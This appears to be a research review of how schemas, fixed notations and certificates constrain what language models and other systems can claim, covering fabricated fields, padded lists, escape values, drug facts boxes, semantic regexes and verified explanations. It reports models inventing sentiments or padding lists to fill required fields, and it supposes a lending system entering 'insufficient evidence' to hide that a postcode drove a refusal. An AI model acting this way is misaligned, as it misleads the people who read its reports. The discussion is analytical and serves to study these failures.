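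Haiku scored 0% because it refused to use the required form in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. Opus broke the format in 39 of 53 trials. The models could refuse only because Usman requested the form in the prompt without enforcing it. Their refusals are honest, but a program that expects JSON will treat them as errors, a problem Usman calls the "refusal tax".

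In an earlier version of the prose task, an instruction not to infer sentiment cut invention from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference to four of six models, including GPT-5.5. It cut Phi-4's rate from 100% to 0%, but only because Phi-4 entered null everywhere. Usman ran only ten trials per model in this test.

### Which fields get invented values

A second set of items consisted of twenty customer support tickets with details such as priority and number of earlier contacts, but no transcript of the customer's call. GPT-5.5 again invented information in 0% of trials in prose and with escape values, but in 100% with required fields. It entered a sentiment in all twenty of those trials, typically "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in three trials. It never invented a customer quote, because the quote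 field accepted any text and the model could write "no quote available".

The field is an enum, so it excludes hedges along with nonsense. "Frustrated" may be a reasonable inference from the ticket, and it may even be true. But the writer can't add "probably, judging by the ticket", so a manager will take it as a report of what the customer said.

The three Claude models invented nothing on the tickets, although Sonnet had invented details in 90% of trials with the posts. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, while Opus returned JSON in its own format, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. When Usman supplied the transcript, all four of these commercial models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals were a response to the missing evidence.

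Usman then enforced the schema on five open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, so they could no longer refuse in prose. They invented answers in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape value and in every trial with one. Across 203 trials, none of them used the escape on sentiment, themes or the quote, but they entered "insufficient_evidence" for the level of controversy twelve times, so they could evidently produce it. Usman concludes that they avoid it where using it would mean giving up an answer. The counts don't establish this, because a habit learned from training data, where sentiment fields nearly always contain a sentiment, would produce the same pattern.

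### Lists that are too short

The *PhantomFill* items are artificial and contain nothing for the fields to report. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) tested a milder conflict on 558 real documents, including emails, receipts and medical case reports. They asked eight open-weight models to list, for example, all the requests in an email, using a schema that required a minimum number of entries. They registered the plan before the full run.

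In one case the email contained a single request, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, then a sentence that contained no request, then "Thanks, Alan". All three entries are quoted accurately from the email, but putting the last two in the list falsely presents them as requests.

When the document had fewer items than the minimum of three or five, the share of lists that were too long depended on how the schema presented that minimum:

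| Condition | Lists longer than the true count |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% |
| Minimum in the prompt, not enforced | 55.4% |
| Minimum enforced by the decoder | 90.1% |
| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0% |

Models make ordinary mistakes even without a minimum, which accounts for the 34.5%. The minimum did not lengthen lists when the document already had enough items, which supports the view that models were filling empty slots. When the minimum is enforced, the decoder all but guarantees a list of the required length, so the list's contents are more informative than its length. About 80% of the extra entries were copied or closely paraphrased from the document but weren't of the requested kind. A program that only checks whether each entry occurs in the source would pass the copied ones. With the unenforced minimum, models invented more of the padding, and about half of the extra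 entries passed such a check.

A checker can make the problem worse. If a list is shorter than the format requires, many software libraries send it back with an error message. When Barali and Paudel did this with Qwen3.5-9B, some of the rejected lists were already correct, and the share of overlong lists among the returned answers rose from 10% to 69%.

Letting the model reason before answering didn't help either. Qwen3.5-9B padded more often with reasoning switched on, and in 88–89% of its padded answers the reasoning contained a phrase saying there were too few items.

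These results support Usman's main finding for open-weight models, but they have limits. The instruction to list all the requests conflicts with a minimum of three, and Barali and Paudel chose to count obeying the minimum as the error. They tested no closed models, and GPT-5.5 rarely padded its list of complaints in Usman's test. Only 0.3% of 9,542 public schemas set a minimum above one, while 7.7% require at least one entry in some list.

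### Do escape values work?

An escape value solved the problem completely for GPT-5.5 but did almost nothing for the smaller models in *PhantomFill*. Barali and Paudel's results fall in between. With "N/A" allowed, half the lists were still too long, and the two smallest models hardly used the option. But their test on documents with no true items and an enforced minimum of one is closer to Usman's. In that test, allowing "N/A" reduced the share of answers with a made-up or irrelevant entry from 82.4% to 30.0%, slightly below the 34.9% for a schema with no minimum. One possible reason for the better result is that they also told the models in the prompt when to use "N/A".

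Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, found that enforcing a format can make models less likely to decline, even when the format always allows it. The models had to choose one of ten software tools for a user's request, or answer "None" if no tool was suitable. The prompt explained "None", and the grammar allowed it. Lee made six comparisons of free and constrained answers, using three small Qwen models in English and Korean. Constrained decoding reduced the share of correct "None" answers in four comparisons, by 8.8 to 29.5 points, and made no clear difference in the other two. It also made the models better at choosing a tool when one was suitable, so a developer who looked only at those requests would see an improvement.

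Larger models show a similar weakness on plain multiple-choice questions. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option from each question, told models they could abstain, and set a penalty for choosing an invalid option. Models still chose an invalid option 9.9% to 52.2% of the time. Even on questions they had reliably answered correctly before the change, Gemini 3.0 Flash did so 9.1% of the time and GPT-4.1 nano 45.5%. Part of the problem therefore lies in how models treat any list of options, including those in JSON schemas.

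When models are encouraged more strongly to decline, they also withhold some true answers. Barali and Paudel added a line saying that a shorter list was fine if the document contained fewer items. This made overlong lists slightly less common than they were with no minimum, but the share of true items that models left out rose from 17.0% to 24.3%. In a small test in Hintsanen's *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from answering any unanswerable questions, but each model also declined one of the ten questions it could have answered from the text.

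Those are errors of caution, but a writer can also use an escape value to hide something. Suppose the lender's form offers four values for the main reason: "debt", "income", "postcode" and "insufficient evidence". A system that refused someone because of their postcode no longer has to give debt as the reason, but it can now enter "insufficient evidence" and appear scrupulous. The applicant may then believe that nobody can tell why the system refused them.

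Scoring hallucinations and omissions separately makes overuse of the escape value easier to see. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of how well models extract data from documents, distinguishes fields that have a value, fields that are explicitly empty and fields that are missing from the answer. It counts a value as a hallucination if the correct entry is empty, and a missing field as an omission if the correct entry has a value. A more specific escape value would also help. A manager can check "call not transcribed" against the ticket, but "insufficient evidence" is too vague to check.

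Both measures depend on someone knowing what the field should contain. The support team can look for a transcript, and the researchers had lists of correct answers. A lender has no list of the reasons a large language model refused each applicant, so it would struggle to show that "insufficient evidence" was the wrong entry.

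## Types, fixed vocabularies and required parts

### The hope for an error-proof notation

People hoped that good notation would prevent errors long before JSON schemas existed. In *The True Method*, written around 1677, Leibniz argued that mathematicians avoid mistakes better than philosophers do because they can easily test their results on paper. For example, they can check that 1,677 × 365 = 612,105 without counting the stones in 365 piles of 1,677.

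One test that Leibniz mentions, casting out nines, uses only the written digits. To check 1,677 × 365 = 612,105, add up the digits of each number until one digit is left, which gives 3, 5 and 6. If the multiplication is right, 3 × 5 must also reduce to 6, and it does, since 3 × 5 = 15 and 1 + 5 = 6. The test can miss errors, and the wrong answer 612,150 would also pass.

Leibniz wanted a "universal characteristic", a written language that would make such tests possible in physics, law and morality. Its symbols would express thoughts as exactly as numerals express numbers, and people would settle disagreements by calculating. Writers could go wrong only through errors of calculation or grammar, and they could not write about anything they didn't understand.

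Leibniz is less clear about whether bad claims would be impossible to write or only easy to spot. Couturat's *The Logic of Leibniz* (2012 translation) quotes a 1678 letter in which Leibniz says that "chimeras" could not be written in these characters. But he told Henry Oldenburg that people who tried to write about something they didn't understand would either learn what to write or produce nonsense that they and their readers would recognize. He also told Oldenburg that a parapet on both sides of a bridge is more useful at night than advice to walk straight. Constrained decoding has the same advantage over an instruction in a prompt.

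Couturat goes further than these letters and concludes that nobody could formulate a false proposition in the characteristic. That is hard to reconcile with a dialogue from 1677, which Couturat also describes. In it Leibniz argues that people may choose their signs freely, but that truth then depends on whether the relations between the signs match the relations between the things. A writer can still arrange the signs in a way that doesn't match. Leibniz promised only what reasoning can establish from the information given, and said that some experience would always have to supply that information.

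In the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), Ludwig Wittgenstein expressed a narrower hope, for a language that never uses one sign in two ways. Everyday words often have several uses. People use "is" to attach a property to a thing, to state that two things are equal, or to state that something exists. In "Green is green", the first word could be someone's surname and the last a color. Wittgenstein thought philosophy was full of the confusions this causes, and called for "a symbolism which excludes them". He added that the logical notation of Frege and Russell was such a language but still did not exclude all errors.

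Even a perfect notation of this kind would remove only confusions between meanings. If "green" had exactly one meaning, someone could still write that a blue car is green.

### Why a fixed grammar allows falsehoods

We can turn this into a general argument with three premises:

1. The grammar is fixed. The form of a sentence alone determines whether it is well formed and what it means, so neither changes with the facts.
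2. At least one sentence in the language is true in some circumstances and false in others.
3. Someone can write that sentence in circumstances where it is false.

In those circumstances the sentence is still well formed and still means the same thing, so the writer has stated a falsehood.

Wittgenstein accepted versions of the first two premises. According to the *Tractatus*, the rules of syntax must not mention what signs mean, and a picture represents the same thing whether it is true or false. We have to compare it with reality to find out which it is. We can understand a sentence without knowing whether it is true, which would be impossible if its form guaranteed its truth.

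The argument shows only that a falsehood is possible in some circumstances. If a card can carry only the sentence "It is raining", nobody can use it to state a falsehood when it is raining. But most explanation languages contain sentences that can't be true together. A refusal form that allows both "The main reason was debt" and "The main reason was postcode" permits at least one false entry for every applicant, whatever the system did.

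The argument doesn't apply to a language if one of the premises fails. The grammar might change with the facts, as when a programmer generates a new one from each applicant's file. The language might contain only sentences that are always true or always false, like those of pure mathematics, but such sentences can't tell an applicant why the system refused the loan. Or writing a sentence might make it true, as with a note that reads "Someone wrote this note."

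The argument also doesn't apply to contradictions, since they are never true, which is why Euler's circles can exclude them.

Any format can exclude a particular claim by providing no way to express it. If "postcode" is not among the permitted reasons, nobody can blame an applicant's postcode, even when it was the real reason, because the grammar is the same for every applicant. It is therefore safest to exclude claims that could never be true, or that readers can do without even when they are true. Apart from contradictions, the main candidates are category errors, incomplete claims and vague claims.

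### Category errors

A category error applies an idea to the wrong kind of thing. "The applicant's postcode is twice as high as the limit" is an example, because postcodes are labels and have no size, even if made of digits. Programmers exclude such claims with types, which specify what kind of value may go where. If a form's "twice as high" field accepts only amounts of money, a writer cannot enter a postcode there but can still enter the wrong income.

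*Automating the Design of Graphical Presentations of Relational Information* (Mackinlay, 1986) applied the same idea to charts. Mackinlay treated charts as sentences in graphical languages, each with its own syntax and semantics, and built a program called APT that chose a suitable chart for a database. APT had to follow the rule that a language can express a set of facts only if one of its sentences encodes all the facts in the set and no others. The requirement to encode no other facts rules out over-specific charts.

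Mackinlay's example is a database of cars from 1979. Suppose a bar chart has one bar for each car, rising to the level of a country's name on the vertical axis. The chart shows every car's country, so it passes the first part of the criterion. But people read a longer bar as more of something. If "USA" is at the top of the axis, the American cars have the longest bars and look bigger or better than the others. Mackinlay includes this reading in the semantics of bar charts, where a longer bar means a higher-ranked value. The chart therefore implies that the countries have an order, which they don't, so it fails the second part.

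The database labels each kind of value so that the program can avoid this mistake:

| Information | Kind of value | Is bar length suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Number from 3,500 to 13,000 | Yes |
| Repair record | Ordered list from "Great" to "Terrible" | Yes |
| Country | Unordered list | No |

For countries, the program can draw a plot chart, which puts a mark where a car's row meets a country's column. All the marks are the same size, so their size doesn't imply a ranking. The countries' names must still appear in some sequence along the axis, and Mackinlay acknowledges that people sometimes read an order into that too, in which case the plot chart would also fail. The usual convention is to ignore the sequence, so whether a chart contains a category error depends partly on what its readers have learned.

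Conventions also determine what a chart can't express. Suppose each car has exactly one mark, and the mark's position along an axis shows its price:

price = scale × (position + offset)

The scale and offset are the same for every mark. Mackinlay proves that such a chart cannot show two prices for one car, because a mark has only one position and the formula converts each position into one price. This prevents a mistake if every car has a single list price, but it also means the chart cannot show that two dealers charge different prices for the same model. Letting each mark represent a car-price pair instead of a car would remove this limit.

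The sample data lists the Accord as a German car, although its maker, Honda, is Japanese. A plot chart that put the Accord in the German column would still satisfy both parts of the criterion, because the "facts" are whatever the database contains.

### Incomplete claims

Some true statements mislead because they leave out a number that readers need. Suppose a treatment reduces the risk of a disease from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. An advertisement can truthfully say that it "halves your risk", but the same slogan would fit a much more useful treatment:

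| | Cases per 1,000 without treatment | Cases per 1,000 with treatment | Relative reduction | Cases avoided per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| Common disease | 400 | 200 | 50% | 200 |

A schema can prevent the incomplete version by requiring both counts and providing no field for the relative reduction or for free text. The writer then has to enter 2 and 1, and can't say only that the treatment halves the risk. Readers can still work out the 50% reduction from the counts. The schema should also fix the denominator at 1,000. Otherwise the writer could enter "1 in 500" and "1 in 1,000", which are correct but harder to compare.

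The schema would also accept 400 and 200 for the rare disease, since those numbers are just as well formed. If nobody has measured the risk without treatment, a required field may lead the writer to invent a figure, as happened with the forms in the previous section.

*The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes a real version of this slogan. An advertisement said that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, cuts the risk of stroke "by nearly half". Over four years, the risk was 2.8% without the drug and 1.5% with it, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. (The article swaps the two groups by mistake.) Earlier studies found that both patients and doctors overestimate a drug's benefit when they see only the relative reduction.

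In the researchers' survey, only 13% of drug advertisements in magazines gave numbers for benefits. American rules required a true statement about a drug's "effectiveness", but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted this to mean what the drug is for, not how well it works. An advertiser could therefore comply without giving any evidence of benefit, whereas a box that requires a percentage is much harder to fill with something else.

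Schwartz and Woloshin's drug facts box is a one-page table that shows how often each outcome occurs with and without the drug. Their box for Abilify, when added to another antidepressant, shows that 11% more patients had a clinically important response than with a placebo, and 21% more had akathisia, a severe restlessness. The advertisement for Abilify gave no figure for the benefit and listed akathisia among milder side effects such as headache.

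In 2009 Schwartz, Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published two randomized trials of the drug facts box. The first used advertisements for two heartburn drugs, and the second used advertisements for a statin and a blood thinner that help to prevent heart disease. They invented names for the drugs but used real data. One group saw advertisements with the box, and the other saw similar advertisements with the standard list of risks. The results below come from Schwartz and Woloshin and from Wiencke's article in Dartmouth's medical magazine, *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*.

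| Result | With drug facts boxes | With standard information |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized that one heartburn drug was a lot more effective | 70% | 8% |
| Chose the better heartburn drug | 68% | 31% |
| Knew how much the statin reduced the risk of heart attack | 72% | 9% |

The heartburn trial had 109 people in the first group and 122 in the second. Wiencke reports that in the other trial, 65% of the people without boxes overestimated the statin's benefit by a factor of ten or more.

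These differences are large, but they don't show that the table itself is better than prose. The people with standard information had no figures for how well the drugs worked, so they could hardly have answered correctly except by guessing. A fairer test of the layout would give the other group the same numbers in a paragraph. The trials are better evidence for requiring the numbers. The researchers also designed the box, and by 2013 they owned shares in Informulary, a company they had founded.

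Everyone in the first group could still read the slogans in the advertisements, so the format excluded incomplete claims only from the boxes.

Schwartz and Woloshin ran two larger trials in 2011, each with 2,944 people. In one, they compared ways of writing the numbers and found that percentages alone worked as well as, and sometimes better than, percentages combined with counts. In the other, they tested short explanations in words. For example, a drug can lower cholesterol without reducing heart attacks, so a true figure for cholesterol may lead readers to expect a benefit that nobody has shown. When the researchers explained this, 71% of people chose a drug that reduced heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% without the explanation. A similar note about the uncertain safety of new drugs raised the share who chose an older, equally effective drug from 34%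 to 53%.

So complete numbers were not enough for many readers. The explanations helped them see what the numbers did not establish, but a schema limited to counts could not include those explanations.

### Vague descriptions

A claim can be complete and still be too vague to test. Researchers have met this problem when describing neurons, the individual units in a language model's network. A neuron responds, or activates, more strongly to some text than to other text. If someone describes a neuron as responding to "years between 2000 and 2003", it isn't clear whether 2000 and 2003 count.

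That example comes from Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They decided to include both years, and remarked that explanations in ordinary language "often need their own explanations". They were checking GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 had also scored these descriptions, and Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of those that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

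For each description, the researchers measured precision, the share of matching texts that activate the neuron, and recall, the share of activating texts that the description covers. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so even these highly rated descriptions were often wrong. They also replaced a neuron's activity with its activity on a different text, and found no evidence that this changed the model's answers in the way the descriptions implied.

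GPT-4's scores were too generous partly because each used only ten passages, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description says "2000 and 2001". The ten passages will rarely mention 2001, so the description can get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

Vagueness can't explain all of these errors. One neuron was described as "days of the week", which is clear enough, but in the test sentences it responded to "Wednesday" and not to "Thursday". A more exact language would help with the years example, but "days of the week" would still be a false description of this neuron.

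Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed a more exact language for this purpose. It describes features, which are patterns of activity that can spread across many neurons and often correspond to a recognizable concept. The language borrows its name and some of its notation from regular expressions, which programmers use to search for patterns of characters. These are its main parts:

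| Part | Example | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | Exactly "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | Members of the category, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "Green" in "Green Party" but not in "green apple" |
| Optional part | `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` | "a red rose" and "a daisy" |

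Parts written next to each other must occur in that order, as in the last example, and a vertical bar between two parts means "or".

In the paper, the context example has "symbol" where the table has "field". Under the definitions of Boggust and colleagues, the version with "symbol" would match only the word "color", not "Green". This is probably a slip, but the example is still well-formed, so no grammar checker would flag it.

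One of their features responds to times followed by "p.m.". Its semantic regex is `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`. The first part matches any time, and the second requires the exact text "p.m." right after it. A prose description of the same feature mentioned times "in the 'p.m.' format", and one reader took this to mean any time in the evening.

Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with two common methods for describing features in prose. One gives a language model up to twenty passages with the activating words marked. The other gives it five passages as lists of tokens, with a number for how strongly the feature responded to each token. GPT-4o mini wrote all the descriptions and learned the semantic regex notation from a short definition and a few examples. The features came from two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

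| | Semantic regex | Prose from token lists | Prose from marked passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in characters | 41 | 55 | 139 |
| Identical description from different samples | 33.6% | 12.2% | 0.0% |

The second row comes from a test in which GPT-4o mini described the same feature five times, each time from a different random sample of passages. The new language made repeated wording more common, but most descriptions still varied. The prose descriptions are longer partly because of padding. For a feature that responds to "54", the semantic regex is just `[:symbol 54:]`, while one prose description added that the number may be a year or a time and often has to do with events.

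Semantic regexes were about as accurate as prose, but not clearly more accurate. The researchers made eighteen comparisons, using six measures on three sets of features. In five of these, a statistical test confirmed that semantic regexes were at most 5% worse than prose. The five included all three comparisons for "clarity", which tests whether a description can be used to write new text that activates the feature. In the other thirteen, the test couldn't rule out a larger gap, but that doesn't show there was one. GPT-4o mini also served as the judge, and it was trained on far more English than text in the new notation.

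We would expect roughly this from the fixed-grammar argument. The rules make a description more definite, but they can't ensure that it is true because they don't check it against the feature.

The language may still help people understand a true description. In one study, 24 AI experts, all from the researchers' own institution, read a description and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that should not. Their score was the difference between the feature's strongest response to the first three and its response to the fourth. Average scores were as high or higher with semantic regexes for 9 of the 12 features. The study was small, and it didn't test how readers fare with false descriptions, because the researchers deliberately picked features for which both descriptions were accurate.

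Extra words in the prose descriptions caused some of the mistakes. One feature responded to "expected to", and its prose description added that the phrase often signals anticipation. A participant therefore thought that a sentence merely mentioning the phrase would not activate the feature, but the sentence activated it strongly. The semantic regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, does not mention anticipation.

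In other cases, short descriptions misled people. One feature responded to days of the week within full sentences, but its semantic regex was only `[:field days of the week:]`. Many participants wrote single words such as "Monday", which barely activated it, while the longer prose description led them to write longer phrases. Another feature responded to famous names such as Taylor Swift. Boggust and colleagues point out that its semantic regex, `[:field musician:]`, wrongly implies that the word "guitarist" would also activate it strongly.

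Some vagueness also remains inside the notation. The rules don't specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` matches "Fruit" with a capital letter. More importantly, a field can contain any English phrase. For example, `[:field years between 2000 and 2003:]` is well formed, but whether it includes 2000 and 2003 is as unclear as in the original description. A careful writer could list the four years as separate symbols, but the rules don't require this.

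A fixed vocabulary would close that gap if every permitted category came with a list of its members. Such a list is easy to write for days of the week and much harder for musicians. Without these lists, a program can still test `[:symbol 54:]` by searching for "54", but testing `[:field musician:]` requires a judgment about what counts as a musician. Boggust and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to make that judgment.

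## Claims that must come with a proof or a check

The argument about fixed grammars applies only if the facts never affect which sentences a writer may use. The facts do affect this when a language admits a claim only if a checker accepts its certificate. A certificate is material attached to a claim that lets the checker, a simple program, confirm the claim.

A reader could check the claim that 8,051 is not prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on, but with the certificate "83 × 97" the reader needs only one multiplication. Nobody can produce such a certificate for 8,053, which is prime. Someone can still type "8,053 is not prime", but a publisher who prints only claims with valid certificates will not print it.

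### Proof-carrying code

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula used certificates to make it safe to run software from strangers. For example, a user may want an operating system to run a small filter that picks out certain network packets. The filter runs fastest inside the core of the system, but a faulty one could read memory that it shouldn't touch. A signature from the author doesn't solve this, because trusted people also make mistakes. Necula's method has four steps:

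1. The owner of the system publishes a safety policy, with rules such as which parts of memory a program may read.
2. The author writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The system works out from the program itself which statement the proof has to establish, and a checker tests the proof against that statement.
4. If the proof is valid, the system runs the program without further checks.

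The author can spend days finding the proof or use an unreliable tool, since a bad proof will fail at step 3. The owner has to trust only the policy and the software that carries out that step. According to Necula, a simple proof checker takes a couple of pages of code. Skipping checks during the run also saves time. Necula's filters were ten times faster than equivalent ones in an interpreted language that checked every use of memory.

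If someone alters the program or the proof on the way, the check normally fails. If the check still passes, the program still obeys the policy, though it may do a different job. One of Necula's example programs adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires it to read only valid memory and to return an integer, so a program that always returned 0 could also pass.

### Certified numbers

Solatorio borrowed the idea for Proof-Carrying Numbers, where the certificate is just the identifier of a database entry. In a demonstration, someone asks a chatbot for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024. The chatbot queries a World Bank database, which returns 5.69201612823412% with the identifier 0328. The chatbot writes "5.69%" and attaches the identifier. The demonstration's policy requires an exact match, so the reader sees a warning even though the answer is correct to two decimal places.

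A number without an identifier never gets a badge. With the identifier attached, other answers would fare as follows under Solatorio's definitions:

| Number in the answer | Policy | Display |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Round to one decimal | Verified |
| 6.4% | Round to a whole number | Verified |
| "about 5.5%" | Within 0.3 points, if the text says "about" | Verified |
| 5.5% | Within 0.3 points, if the text says "about" | Warning |

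The badge for 6.4% shows a flaw in the rounding rule. As Solatorio defines it, the program rounds both numbers and tests whether the results are equal. The claimed 6.4 and the database value of 5.69 both round to 6, so they match, even though 6.4 is not a rounded form of 5.69. Rounding only the database value would fix this.

Solatorio proves that every badge rests on a match with some entry, which follows directly from how the display program works. A stricter policy can remove badges but never add one. These guarantees only show agreement with the chosen database, so if the World Bank published a wrong figure, the program would certify it.

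The check also does not cover the words around the number. If the model wrote "inflation in the Philippines was 5.7%" and attached the identifier for growth, the number would still match and get its badge. In a milder case from the demonstration, the model wrote that growth "is projected to be" 5.69%, although nothing in the database entry marked the figure as a projection. Under a rounding policy, a badge would have appeared next to that sentence.

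### Certified steps of reasoning

*Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) extends certificates from single numbers to whole calculations. It is based on the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic that matches proofs with programs. A proof that P implies Q corresponds to a program that turns evidence for P into evidence for Q, and checking the proof means checking that each step of the program receives the right type of input.

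Perrier asked GPT-5 to solve grade-school word problems from a test called GSM8K and to write each solution as a small program. In one problem, a raspberry bush has 6 clusters of 20 fruit and 67 loose ones. The program lists 6, 20 and 67 as counts and then has two steps:

- 6 × 20 = 120 (count)
- 120 + 67 = 187 (count)

A step is well typed if it has the right number and kind of inputs and their units are compatible. Addition, for example, requires both inputs to have the same unit. The checker also looks for a path of well-typed steps from the premises to the answer, and this solution passes.

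In another problem, Joseph spent $500 in May and $60 less in June, and the task is to find the total. The program labeled 500 as dollars but 60 as a count, so the subtraction 500 − 60 was not well typed. The final answer, $940, was correct. A strict check rejected the solution because of the labeling error, while a loose check that ignored units accepted it.

The typing rules also allow a more serious error, which is accepting a wrong solution. If the model had added the three numbers about the raspberries, it would have written 6 + 20 + 67 = 93. All three are counts, so the addition is well typed, and it leads from the premises to an answer. The rules don't test whether the program fits the story.

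| Check | Correct among accepted solutions | Correct among rejected solutions | Questions with an accepted solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 87.2% | 40.9% | 70.4% |
| Strict | 91.6% | 42.4% | 56.3% |

These results cover 199 questions, with several attempts at each. The check is useful as a filter, but 43 of the 514 solutions that passed the strict version were wrong. Even the strict version allows unit errors in up to a fifth of the steps. Perrier estimates that only 40–60% of correct answers came with a fully typed derivation, and suggests that much of the remaining reasoning relies on implicit steps and common sense.

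Voting among the solutions that passed the loose check answered 69.8% of the questions correctly. Perrier compares this with 19.6% for answers without any reasoning, but much of that gap may come from the reasoning. The 41.2% accuracy without type checking is a fairer comparison. Enforcing the format through constrained decoding, instead of filtering finished solutions, reduced accuracy to 48.9%.

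Perrier calls a successful conversion into a typed proof a strong certificate of "computational faithfulness". The check doesn't support that description, because it doesn't examine the model. GSM8K has been public for years, so a model could remember that the answer is 187 and then write a valid derivation. Perrier also compared certified programs with the model's reasoning in prose and found that 43% matched fully, 38% partly and 19% poorly. But the same model wrote both texts, and Perrier concedes that the written reasoning may not be what drives the answer. A valid derivation shows that the answer follows from the premises, but a checker needs access to the system itself to certify how it reached that answer.

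### Certifying a reason for refusal

The lender's rule refuses an applicant who has a listed postcode (p), or who has both high debt (d) and a low income (i). This rule, p ∨ (d & i), is short enough for a checker to use directly. Applicant A has a listed postcode and high debt, but not a low income.

A reason is sufficient if holding its features fixed guarantees the same decision whatever the other features are. To test whether A's high debt is sufficient, the checker keeps debt high and tries every combination of the other two features:

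| Listed postcode? | Low income? | Decision with high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Refuse |
| No | No | Accept |

The last line breaks the guarantee, so the checker rejects "because of high debt". It can also give a counterexample, an applicant with high debt whom the system would accept. Adding A's income to the reason doesn't help, because that applicant has the same income as A. If the checker instead keeps the postcode listed, the system refuses in all four combinations, so "because of a listed postcode" passes.

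"Because of a listed postcode and high debt" is sufficient too, since adding a feature can't weaken the guarantee. The lender can exclude this padded version by requiring a minimal sufficient reason, which *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines as one that stops being sufficient if any one of its features is dropped. The only minimal sufficient reason for A is {p}.

The same work describes a simple way to find one. The program starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time, keeping a feature only if the guarantee fails without it. For A, it keeps p, then drops d and i. This takes three tests, whereas there are eight possible sets of features.

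The program has to drop features in sequence. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, warn that two features can each be irrelevant alone but matter together. Applicant B, who has all three features, is a good example. If only B's postcode can vary, debt and income still guarantee refusal. If only B's debt can vary, the postcode guarantees it. If both can vary, the system may accept B. (The order of testing also determines whether B's reason is {p} or {d, i}, a choice that can itself mislead.)

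### The cost for neural networks

A checker can try every case when there are three yes-or-no features, but 30 such features give more than a billion cases, and a neural network that classifies photographs has thousands of inputs with many possible values each. Programs called verifiers therefore check whole ranges of inputs at once. They calculate upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs. If the decision stays the same even at the worst bounds, it is the same for every input in the range.

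These bounds can be too loose. Suppose a network calculates x − x for some x between 0 and 1. The result is always 0, but a verifier that bounds each x separately can conclude only that the result lies between −1 and 1. Loose bounds can prevent a verifier from confirming a true claim, but they can't lead it to confirm a false one. Verifiers tighten the bounds by splitting the problem into smaller cases, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

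Verifiers therefore need time limits, so their explanations may include irrelevant features. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) gives an example with a small network that diagnoses breast cancer from nine features. The usual method showed that features 1 to 5 and 8 could vary without changing the diagnosis. It found that varying feature 6 could change the diagnosis, and it ran out of time on 7 and 9. The resulting explanation was {6, 7, 9}, although 7 and 9 might be irrelevant.

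De Palma and colleagues instead label a feature "unknown" when time runs out, and let it keep varying during later tests. In the same example, their method labeled feature 7 unknown and found that features 6, 8 and 9 could each change the diagnosis. The checker assigns the "unknown" label, so a writer can't use it as an escape value to hide a reason.

The distinction matters more for large networks. The researchers also explained how a network with about 230,000 simple units classified an image of a handwritten digit. Mainly because of timeouts, the usual explanation covered too much of the image to be of much use. With the new method, the pixels that could change the answer covered a small area and pointed to a recognizable change in the digit.

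Boumazouza and colleagues reduce the computation needed by using bounds to discard many pixels at once. They produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on small color photographs. Their explanations are sufficient but may not be minimal, because the bounds can fail to show that a pixel is unnecessary.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is even harder, because it requires searching over sets of features and checking each set over all inputs. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard for general networks, and researchers believe the class Σ₂ᴾ is harder than NP. It also reports that verifiers still can't handle state-of-the-art networks. They therefore can't be used on large language models.

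Simpler models are easier to check. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies models that score each feature separately and add up the scores. The loan rule is such a model if a listed postcode scores two points, high debt and low income score one point each, and the system refuses anyone with at least two points. To test a reason, the checker gives every other feature its lowest score. The total is then 2 for a listed postcode, which is enough for a refusal, but only 1 for high debt. For models like this, the number of tests needed to find a smallest reason grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* extends the approach to more accurate models in which features interact.

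Many of these guarantees also cover only small changes to the input. Suppose A's debt is far above the lender's limit and a checker lets each amount vary by only 5%. The checker may find that the decision stays the same even with no amount held fixed, so the smallest sufficient reason is the empty set. That is correct for the tested range, but a letter that listed no reasons would not help A.

### Proofs that test an explanation

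Certificates can also test explanations of how a whole model works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) started this line of work with 151 small transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Each received four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to return the largest. On average, they were right for 99.92% of the roughly 17 million possible lists.

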